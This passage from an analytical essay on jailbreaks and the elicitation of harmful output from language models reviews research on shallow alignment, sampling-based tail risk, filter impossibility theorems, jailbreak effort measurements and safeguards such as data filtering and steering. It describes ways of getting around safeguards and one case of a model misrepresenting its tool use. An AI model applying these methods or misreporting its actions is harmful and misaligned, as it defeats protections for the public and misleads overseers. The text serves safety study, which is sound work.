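Later work supports the idea of deeper training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard DPO across three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. However, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as a harmful reply goes on. These signs are clearest when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model may therefore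 have the information it needs to stop, even when its next words do not reflect it.

### Do these explanations need the elicitation claim?

None of these explanations depends on the elicitation claim. Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation require only that some prompts exist where training signals conflict or are missing. Shallow safety can fail without a special prompt, since random sampling can occasionally produce the harmful opening. A model could have all these weaknesses while some harmful replies remain possible but unlikely under every prompt.

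Gaps in coverage and shallow training can explain failures even if the mixture account is also true. A prompt that makes refusal an implausible continuation works by raising the starting model's odds of harm, as in the mixture theorem. But the accounts have different implications for further training. If failures come from gaps in coverage and shallow training, broader and deeper training could fix them. If an ill-behaved component survives with a lower prior but the same rate, more training of the same kind only makes the necessary prompt longer.

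Both predictions are compatible with lower success rates on a fixed set of attacks, so the improvements by Su and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues do not show which is correct. Measuring how the required prompt length changes as training continues would be more informative. With a fixed rate, each further million-fold reduction in the prior adds the same number of sentences to the required prompt. The flat slope that Ackerman and Panickssery found for insults does not fit that pattern, but they tested only up to 48 examples on one 8-billion-parameter model.

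## If harmful text already has some probability, is a special prompt needed?

Harmful text can appear without a special prompt if the model answers often enough. If each answer is independently harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the expected number is np. If p is one in a million, 100 million answers will contain about 100 harmful ones, even if nobody is trying to get them. TechRound reported that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025. At that rate, it would produce 100 million answers in about an hour.

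If one answer in a million is harmful, a service that sends a million answers a day will send one harmful answer a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is only 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

Repeating a request also works on models that no prompt can make more likely to be rude. The model that ignores its prompt and is rude 1% of the time has a 99% chance of giving at least one rude reply in 459 tries. Repetition doesn't work with greedy decoding, where the same request always gets the same answer, or when truncated sampling has removed the necessary words.

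Making an output rarer protects much better against repeated tries than against a well-chosen prompt. If each try has probability p of producing a harmful answer, it takes about 4.6/p tries to have a 99% chance of getting at least one, so a million-fold cut in p multiplies the number of tries by a million. In the mixture theorem, the same cut in the prior adds only a fixed number of sentences to the prompt.

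### Measured rates without a jailbreak

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated such rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a model awaiting release write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. The researchers sampled conversations uniformly instead of picking difficult ones, and analysed about 1.3 million.

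The forecasts differed from the rates after release by a median factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), simulating deployment cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations, but would occur about ten times in 100 million.

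Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for rarer failures by repeating the same requests many times. They gave five safety-trained open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, without any jailbreak. They used an automatic judge to check for harmful answers, first in one greedy answer to each request and then in 10,000 random samples.

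| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one in every 50,000 harmless answers, those mistakes alone would produce a figure of about 18%, enough to account for Olmo's entire result. Mistakes would have to be more frequent to explain the much higher figures for the Llama and Qwen models.

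Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20. They steered the model's internal state to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a certain rude reply once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives it half the time. Each such reply from the altered model then counts as 1/5,000 of a rude reply.

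### When requests differ in risk

Real requests have different values of p. If request i has probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A few unusual requests can account for nearly all of this risk. Suppose people send ten million different letters. Ten of them get a rude reply half the time, and the rest get one once in a billion times. We should expect about five rude replies, almost all to those ten letters. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen letters would have only a 1% chance of including any of the ten. The worst case therefore depends on the upper tail of p, meaning the few requests most likely to get a harmful reply.

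Ordinary differences in wording can move a request into this tail. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the riskiest rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 1 in 200 billion to about 1 in 670. The lower estimate is far too small to check by direct sampling, but the researchers confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers in fewer samples.

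These rewordings support the weak form of the elicitation claim but are far from establishing the strong form. However, the strong form doesn't have to be true for someone to get harmful output by repeating a request.

### Forecasting the riskiest requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the upper tail from a small test. They call a request's value of p its elicitation probability and define Q(n) as the level that one request in n reaches or exceeds. For example, Q(1,000) is roughly the highest probability one would expect among 1,000 requests.

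Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. They give each request the score −log(−log p), which rises with p, and assume that the tail of the scores resembles that of a Gumbel distribution. The logarithm of the share of requests above a given score is then nearly a straight-line function of the score. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The result is a power law:

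−log Q(n) ≈ C n⁻ᶜ

where C and c are positive constants. Suppose the riskiest one in 100 letters has a probability of 10⁻⁸ of getting a rude reply, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in n halves the exponent, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one letter in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A developer could therefore foresee a serious risk from a test in which no letter got a rude reply.

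Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 generated requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances, using two 2024 Claude models and their base versions. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In most experiments, the elicitation probability was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other harmful answers.

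The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict results for 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the rest must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute difference was below 0.02. Forecasts that instead assumed a normal distribution of scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the original forecasts.

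The researchers also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer from a set of requests when the model answers each request once. Using 1,000 requests, they predicted this chance for sets of up to 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The chance could be high even when no single request had a high elicitation probability.

They argue that forecasts for billions of requests would need only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 requests to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, at least twice as many as they tested. They also assume that test requests come from the same distribution as requests in actual use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise lists the need for an explicit distribution over prompts as a main difficulty in estimating rare behaviour.

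Even a test drawn from the right distribution can miss a rare kind of request. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous prompt that occurs once in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but it would appear about a hundred times in ten billion prompts during use. If the common prompts reveal little about the rare ones, no method that uses only the common prompts can predict the danger.

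Schwarzer and Niekum found this kind of error on real prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a reply began with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. They propose fine-tuning the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. On these prompts, a version of this fine-tuning designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 for one small model.

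### Why repeated tries often follow a power law

The requests with the lowest p, the chance of success on each try, matter to someone who repeats a fixed set of requests and wants as many as possible to succeed at least once. The chance that a request fails k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. At p = 0.5, it is below 0.1% after ten tries.

Now suppose that p varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the requests. The average chance of success on one try is still 50%, but the average chance that all k tries fail is

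∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1)

The average failure rate is 9% after ten tries and 1% after 99. Easy requests succeed early, so after k tries the remaining failures come mostly from requests whose chance of success per try, p, is below about 1/k. The average failure rate therefore falls as a power law, even though each request's own failure probability falls exponentially.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove more generally that the average failure rate falls as k⁻ᵇ if the density of p near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The same pattern appears in harmless tasks. When small models repeatedly attempted 128 mathematics problems, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average across problems followed a power law.

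Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this idea for forecasting in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with the required shape near zero. They used 100 tries per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries, and their average error was 1.66 percentage points.

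Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is constant. In this theory, each request has a barrier E and succeeds with average probability e⁻ᴱ. The barriers approximately follow a normal distribution, so p has fewer extremely small values than a power law requires. After N tries, the requests still failing are roughly those with E above log N. Their share falls faster and faster as N grows, so the exponent rises in proportion to log N.

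Suppose p is typically one in 100 and its standard deviation is one power of ten. The share of requests with p below 1/N is then 50% at N = 100, 16% at 1,000, 2.3% at 10,000 and 0.13% at 100,000. Each tenfold increase in N divides the share by a larger factor (about 3, 7 and 17), whereas under a power law the factor would stay the same. In tests on two small open models, Biroli's formula was more accurate than a fixed power law at predicting the results of many tries from the results of a few.

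A finite set of requests also changes the curve. Once only the hardest request remains, the chance that it keeps failing falls exponentially with each further attempt. Other researchers had reported a late exponential phase like this, and Biroli attributes it to the limited number of requests in the test.

Because p varies between requests, a developer who extrapolates from its average will overestimate how many requests eventually succeed. The average of (1 − p)ᵏ is never smaller than the value calculated from the average p. Comparing models on only a few tries can also rank them wrongly. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

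### Rare answers and dependable control

Repeating a prompt can produce a rare harmful answer, but it doesn't make the next answer any more likely to be harmful, so it establishes neither form of the elicitation claim. Someone who can discard failures still has some control, because they can repeat a request until they get the answer they want. This takes 1/p tries on average, where p is the probability of getting such an answer on each try. Developers can use the same kind of selection among many replies as a defence.

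Sampling many answers works only if the person can recognise a correct one. Anyone can recognise a rude letter, and someone guessing a locker code can try each code on the lock. But someone seeking technical knowledge they lack may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Suppose one answer in a million is correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in a thousand. Among a million answers, it will accept about one correct answer and 1,000 wrong ones.

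Automatic judges make many such mistakes. In a blind check of replies from one small model, Biroli found that only 14% of the answers one judge had flagged as harmful were actually harmful, compared with 79% for another. These judges had to decide only whether an answer was harmful, which is easier than deciding whether complicated instructions would work.

Harms that need many correct steps are much rarer still. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right with an independent probability of 0.1, its chance of completing the task is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Even if all 2.5 billion daily prompts asked for this task, the model would succeed only about once every four days.

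This protection disappears if the person can check each step before moving on, because each step then takes ten tries on average and the whole task takes about 100. The calculation also assumes that success at one step does not make success at the next more likely. If the model instead behaves like a mixture of authors, where one in ten gets every step right and the others get every step wrong, the chance of completing all ten steps is 10%.

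## If such a prompt exists, can anyone find it or show that there is none?

Testers keep finding such prompts, but nobody can show that a real model has none, except within narrow families of prompts. A computer could settle the question by trying every prompt that fits in the context window, but this would take far longer than the age of the universe. Attackers can search much faster because they can use the model's responses to improve their attempts. In tests from 2025 and 2026, experts usually needed hours to find a jailbreak for a well-defended model. The delay deters some attackers, but it protects a model far less than a secret key protects an encrypted message.

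### The number of prompts

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of twenty tokens. A computer that tested 10¹⁸ of them every second would need 10⁷⁶ seconds, or about 10⁵⁸ times the age of the universe. For a context window of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts has about 470,000 digits.

The number of prompts is still finite, so the question is decidable, meaning that some program would always answer it correctly in the end. For each prompt, the program would calculate the probability of every possible reply and add up the probabilities of the replies that a fixed rule counts as rude. The largest total would be the highest chance of rudeness that any prompt can produce.

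Proving that a working prompt exists is much easier than proving that none does. Anyone can check a proposed prompt by running the model, but a failed search proves little, because it can miss working prompts even when there are many. If 10⁶⁰ of the 10⁹⁴ prompts worked, a trillion random attempts would have only about a one in 10²² chance of including one. No known search method is fast in every case, since the general problem of finding a prompt for a given answer is NP-complete.

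A guided search can still find a working prompt in a space this large. Bhargava and colleagues had about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts, and took only minutes to find a working prompt for each of nearly half of their random target tokens.

### When the proof supplies the prompt

Some existence proofs also show how to find what they prove exists. The proof of the mixture theorem does this by sampling the prompt from the model's ill-behaved component. Wolf and colleagues approximated that component with a fine-tuned copy of the model, which produced prompts that worked on models both with and without RLHF. They therefore describe such prompts as "computationally tractable".

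An outsider needs such a stand-in more when the component's text is harder to guess. Suppose the rude clerk, who writes one letter in a million, opens every letter with the same ten-digit reference number and then writes only insults, while the polite clerk opens each letter with a random ten-digit number and stays polite. The rude clerk is ten billion times as likely as the polite one to open with that number, so a prompt that opens with it gives the rude clerk a weight of 99.99%. Anyone who has seen one of the rude clerk's letters can copy the number, but others would have to try about five billion numbers on average, because each wrong guess would rule out only one number.

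A longer number would make the prompt even stronger evidence for the rude clerk, but also harder to guess. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't limit how long an outsider would have to search. Ordinary rudeness is much easier to guess than a reference number, since most people can imagine how a rude letter begins.

### Can a filter recognise harmful text?

A developer who cannot list the dangerous prompts might instead use a filter to detect them as they arrive, or to catch harmful replies. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter can do this perfectly, because prompts and replies may contain computer programs. They rely on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter therefore cannot determine for every program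 whether the program would, for example, ever print an insult.

They concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

Their second theorem does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code that a user describes, and that a coded text is as harmful as the original if the user can decode it. Any sentence, even "Thank you for your kind letter", stands for an insult under some code. Without information about which codes the user knows, a filter would have to block everything to be certain of stopping every insult.

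This theorem rules out certainty, but a filter can be useful without it. A thank-you note could be a coded insult, but it almost never is. There are also far more possible codes than prompts that could describe them, so the model could never receive most of them. A filter that reads the prompt as well as the reply may notice the instructions for encoding the reply. Glukhov and colleagues respond that instructions can amount to a program, and that running the model may be the only way to learn the program's result.

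Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user can assemble something harmful from harmless pieces. Someone could ask for a letter with blanks in one conversation and a list of unflattering adjectives in another, then combine the two into a rude letter. A filter that judges each reply separately would allow both, and no single prompt would have produced the rude letter. The user has to know how to combine the pieces, although the model may sometimes help with that. The researchers therefore recommend methods from computer security, such as controlling access and monitoring users.

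### Hardness results from cryptography

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study what a filter with limited computing power can do. Their main theorem states that for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model, and a source of harmful prompts for that model, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Four further theorems change the task, the filter's computing power or the assumption.

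| What the filter tries to do | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reject harmful prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Reject harmful prompts from users who share a secret key with the model | All that run in polynomial time | One-way functions exist |
| Reject harmful prompts from users who know the model's public key | All that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists |
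| Reject harmful replies | All efficient ones, even if they run for longer than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Make harmful prompts safe by editing them | Efficient ones limited to certain kinds of edit | A hidden watermark can survive those edits |

A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a chosen amount of computation to solve. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Public-key encryption lets anyone encode a message that only the holder of a private key can read. Cryptographers assume that secure versions of these three tools exist, but nobody has proved it.

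Each theorem states that some model defeats the filters, which leaves open whether any model in use does. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. They cite a 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum network, in which attackers stole more than $60 million through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

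Ball and colleagues conclude from these theorems that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". That goes further than the proofs, which show only that no filtering method works for every possible model. A developer needs a filter for just one model, and can inspect that model's weights. Ball and colleagues also choose the standard of harm used in the theorem about replies. They note that a filter for replies is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, which is roughly the case for rudeness.

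The theorems do not support the elicitation claim, because each assumes a model that some prompts can make harmful. They do show why a developer might be unable to establish from outside that a model has no such prompts. If only the holder of a secret key can write the harmful prompts, ordinary testing would probably find nothing, but an attacker without the key would be unable to find them either.

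### A guarantee for some prompts

Researchers can sometimes prove that a defence stops a huge family of prompts without trying each one. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) do this in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* with a method called erase-and-check, which protects against attackers who add tokens to a harmful request to make a safety filter overlook it.

Suppose the filter flags "Insult the mayor's hat" as a request for rudeness, but misses it when twenty meaningless tokens follow. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to twenty. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of the shortened versions is the original request, which the filter flags, so twenty-one checks cover all 10⁹⁴ possible endings of twenty tokens.

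Kumar and colleagues prove that the method detects altered harmful requests at least as often as the filter detects the originals, so the guarantee depends on how well the filter works. A filter based on Llama 2 recognised 92% of 520 harmful requests. A smaller classifier, DistilBERT, recognised all 120 in its test after training on similar ones. Without the erasing step, an automated search reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens.

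The amount of computation needed depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 100-token prompt that includes up to six added tokens, the number of versions to check is as follows.

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 586 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 1.3 billion |

In tests with DistilBERT, checking a prompt took 0.01 seconds without erasing, 4.6 seconds when the method allowed for four scattered tokens, and 28 seconds when it allowed for six. Checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions is faster but gives up the guarantee. It still caught more than 90% of the prompts from one automated attack that added as many as twenty tokens at the end.

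More checks also mean more chances to reject a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged one version in 1,000, independently each time, 21 checks would reject 2% of harmless prompts and 10,000 checks would reject nearly all of them. In practice the errors are not independent. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT to accept shortened versions of harmless prompts. The DistilBERT filter accepted 99.2% of harmless prompts when the method allowed for six scattered tokens. The Llama 2 filter accepted 97% when the method allowed for up to twenty tokens at the end.

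The certificate does not cover a request that the attacker has reworded or translated, because erasing tokens would not recover the original. It also does not cover a request that the filter fails to detect in its original form. The prompts in the mixture theorem may contain no request, only several sentences in the style of the ill-behaved component. The certificate applies to how the filter classifies a prompt, not to how the model responds, so it does not rule out a prompt that makes the model rude.

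OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one, probably exist for any model. OpenAI says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

### How much work a jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this effort in hours of expert work. By December 2025, its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

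The effort needed to jailbreak some systems rose sharply. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first model in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness. The second required a new jailbreak that took more than seven hours, about forty times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

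In the December talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours of work, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found that models with public weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In a public competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. AISI attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort that companies put into them.

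The 2026 results do not show a steady rise in the time needed to find a jailbreak. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. The earlier comparison's figure of seven hours is close, but it came from a biology test, so the two do not form a trend. In February, AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours may therefore become a poorer measure of the resources an attack requires.

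OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one hardly affected the model's ability. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak initially succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI made further changes.

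Even so, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Its testers had more help than a real attacker would. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6. The testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with AISI's, because the two groups used different tests and AISI had unusual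 access. Whether testers find a jailbreak at a given price also depends on which attacks they try.

Newer models may be even harder to jailbreak. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a refusal rate on known kinds of attack does not measure how long an expert would need to find a new one.

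### Is a rising cost a real defence?

Cryptography shows that a system can be secure even though a way to break it certainly exists. A 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Trying them all would reveal the key, but at a trillion keys per second this would take about 10¹⁹ years, so the person who encrypted the message has little reason to worry. A proof that a harmful prompt exists is therefore not enough to show that a model is unsafe in practice.

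Language models have nothing close to this margin. A fortyfold increase in effort is about what five extra bits in a key would add for someone guessing blindly. The figure of just over seven hours comes from a single test, and another expert might be quicker. The evidence that an encryption method is secure is that skilled people have tried for years to break it and failed, whereas skilled people who try to break language models usually succeed.

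Much of the difference comes from feedback. A wrong key normally gives no hint about the right one, but a model may answer a near miss with a weaker refusal or part of what the attacker wanted. If a lock with a ten-digit code clicked whenever one digit was right, opening it would take at most 100 tries instead of ten billion. The feedback AISI received on GPT-5.6 may have helped in this way. A developer can therefore make attacks harder by revealing less.

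Safety training can make the necessary prompt longer, but how much this protects the model also depends on the attacker's feedback. In the mixture theorem with β = 1, cutting the ill-behaved component's prior a million-fold adds 14 sentences to the prompt. An attacker with a good stand-in for that component only has to generate 14 more sentences. For an attacker who has to guess blindly, every extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by 50,000, so the same 14 sentences could make the search infeasible.

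A jailbreak is also easier to reuse than a key that protects a single message. If one person spends $14,000 on a universal jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 others, the cost is about $14 each. The 10-minute attack in AISI's comparison took so little time because somebody else had already published the weakness. A developer who runs the model can fix the weakness, so attackers may have to search for a new one. The developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

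A high cost can still prevent harm by delaying attackers. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability and can prepare before it becomes cheap and widely available. The buffer lasts only until an equally capable model with weaker safeguards appears. At the prices in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an attacker who could not afford to break GPT-5.6 Sol could still break Grok 4.5, so the stronger safeguards would keep only the abilities that Grok 4.5 lacks from that attacker.

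## Which safeguards does the argument leave standing?

The argument does not rule out safeguards that do more than make harmful output rarer in a fixed model. For a prompt to lead to real harm, the model must have learned what the harmful output requires, the user must be able to send a long enough prompt, the model must stay the same while it runs, and its output must reach the user. An attacker usually also needs many tries. Developers can work to prevent each of these conditions, but every method has a drawback or leaves a gap.

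| Premise | Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned what the output requires | Filtering the pretraining data | A prompt can supply the missing knowledge |
| The prompt can be as long as necessary | Length limits | Ordinary users need long prompts too |
| The model stays the same while it runs | Activation steering | Strong steering makes the model less useful |
| The user sees whatever the model writes | A separate classifier | The classifier makes mistakes |
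| The user can keep trying | Identity checks and account monitoring | Detection may come too late |

Only data filtering protects a model whose weights anyone can download, because people who run their own copy can switch off everything else.

### Removing the knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the data before pretraining. They first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the data without further checks. A small classifier then identified which of the rest were about biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

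In the main training phase, the researchers discarded every document with at least two listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents. In one version of a shorter final phase, the same rule removed 9.36%. Another version kept documents with those terms if the classifier labeled them harmless, and removed only 4.96%.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tested them with questions that experts had written as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than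 chance, and they showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtering also withstood deliberate retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden subject, and the models still resisted after 10,000 steps. Attackers had usually undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, a rival method, trains a model to scramble its internal states when it processes harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but the same fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

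After filtering the training data, the probability that the model produces a dangerous text is still above zero. As with the model that has never seen the locker code, a working prompt may exist, but it is no use to anyone who lacks the information.

That protection ends when the user can find the information elsewhere and paste it into the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet generate 1,000 questions from scientific abstracts, then gave the tested models the abstract containing each answer. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the information gains little from having a model search for it. That point is less reassuring for models that can combine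 and apply what they read better than the user can, and the tested models were far smaller than the leading ones.

Filtering also works better against some harms than others. A rude letter needs no rare facts, so a model could probably work out how to write one from a description of rudeness. In computer security, repairing a flaw takes largely the same knowledge as exploiting it. For such cases, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model could let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge.

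### Limiting the length of the prompt

A prompt can overcome a low prior only if it is long enough to contain sufficient evidence. In the example of the two clerks, the rude clerk's weight is 0.8% after two rude sentences, 42% after three, and 98.5% after four. Limiting prompts to two sentences would therefore keep that weight below 1%, but few customers could explain their business that briefly.

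Real services face the same problem on a larger scale. Any length limit short enough to exclude every dangerous prompt might also exclude many of the contracts, books and whole programs that people give models to read. Developers have extended context windows to allow these long inputs.

A developer can't use the mixture theorem to set a safe limit on prompt length, because its formula gives only a length that is certain to be enough to bring out the harmful output, and a shorter prompt might also work. Setting a safe limit would require an upper bound on the evidence that any permitted text could supply, including text spread over several messages.

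Length limits are more useful against attacks that depend on many examples. After Ackerman and Panickssery's training, an attack was projected to need about four times as many examples as the model's context window could hold before bad replies returned, so the window's limit would prevent it. Length limits do nothing against short attacks. According to Kahn (2026), the technique that led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 relied on a three-word instruction.

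### Changing the model while it runs

The mixture theorem applies to a frozen model, one whose weights and internal processing stay fixed after training. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, present activation steering as a way around it. The developer adds a vector to the model's internal states as it processes a prompt, pushing it towards good behaviour. If every reply scores either +1 or −1, and the vector separates good replies from bad ones by a sufficient margin, they prove that the average score satisfies

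B ≥ tanh(κr + arctanh B₀)

Here r is the strength of the steering, B₀ is the average score after the same prompt without steering, and κ combines the margin with the size of the vector's effect on the final layer. The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of a good reply with steering ≥ e^(2κr) × odds without steering

Suppose a prompt has made 99% of replies rude, so the odds of a polite one are 1 to 99. With κ = 1 and a strength of 2.5, steering multiplies these odds by 148, so about 60% of replies are polite. A strength of 5 makes more than 99% of them polite.

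The guarantee is that each prompt has some steering strength that is enough, but no single strength is guaranteed to be enough for every prompt. If the developer fixes the strength r in advance, steering multiplies the odds by a constant, as a fixed reward gap does in RLHF, and a user with unlimited evidence can overcome any constant. A model with a fixed vector added to its layers is also a frozen model, so the mixture theorem applies to it whenever it meets the theorem's conditions. Steering is therefore exempt only if the developer raises the strength in response to the prompt. With β = 1 and κ = 1, the developer must add seven units of strength to cancel 14 more sentences of evidence.

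Stronger steering also damages unrelated answers. Wolf and colleagues model this damage as random noise and derive a ceiling on the probability of a correct answer. With some of their constants combined, it is

P ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) a (1 + c²r²/2)]

where P₀ is the probability without steering, a measures how tight the bound is, and c measures how quickly the noise grows. For P₀ = 0.9, a = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the ceiling is 95% with no steering, 91% at a strength of 2.5, and 57% at a strength of 10. The loss at first grows with the square of the strength, while the average score improves roughly in proportion to it, so a little steering can bring a large benefit at a small cost.

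The experiments on Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, fit this pattern. Steering at a strength of 2.5 changed the average behaviour from bad to good with only a moderate loss of accuracy on test questions. But the experiments used ordinary harmful requests, not prompts written to defeat the steering. An attacker could look for a prompt after which the steering vector no longer separates good replies from bad ones, and the theorem's guarantee would then no longer apply.

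### Adding a separate classifier

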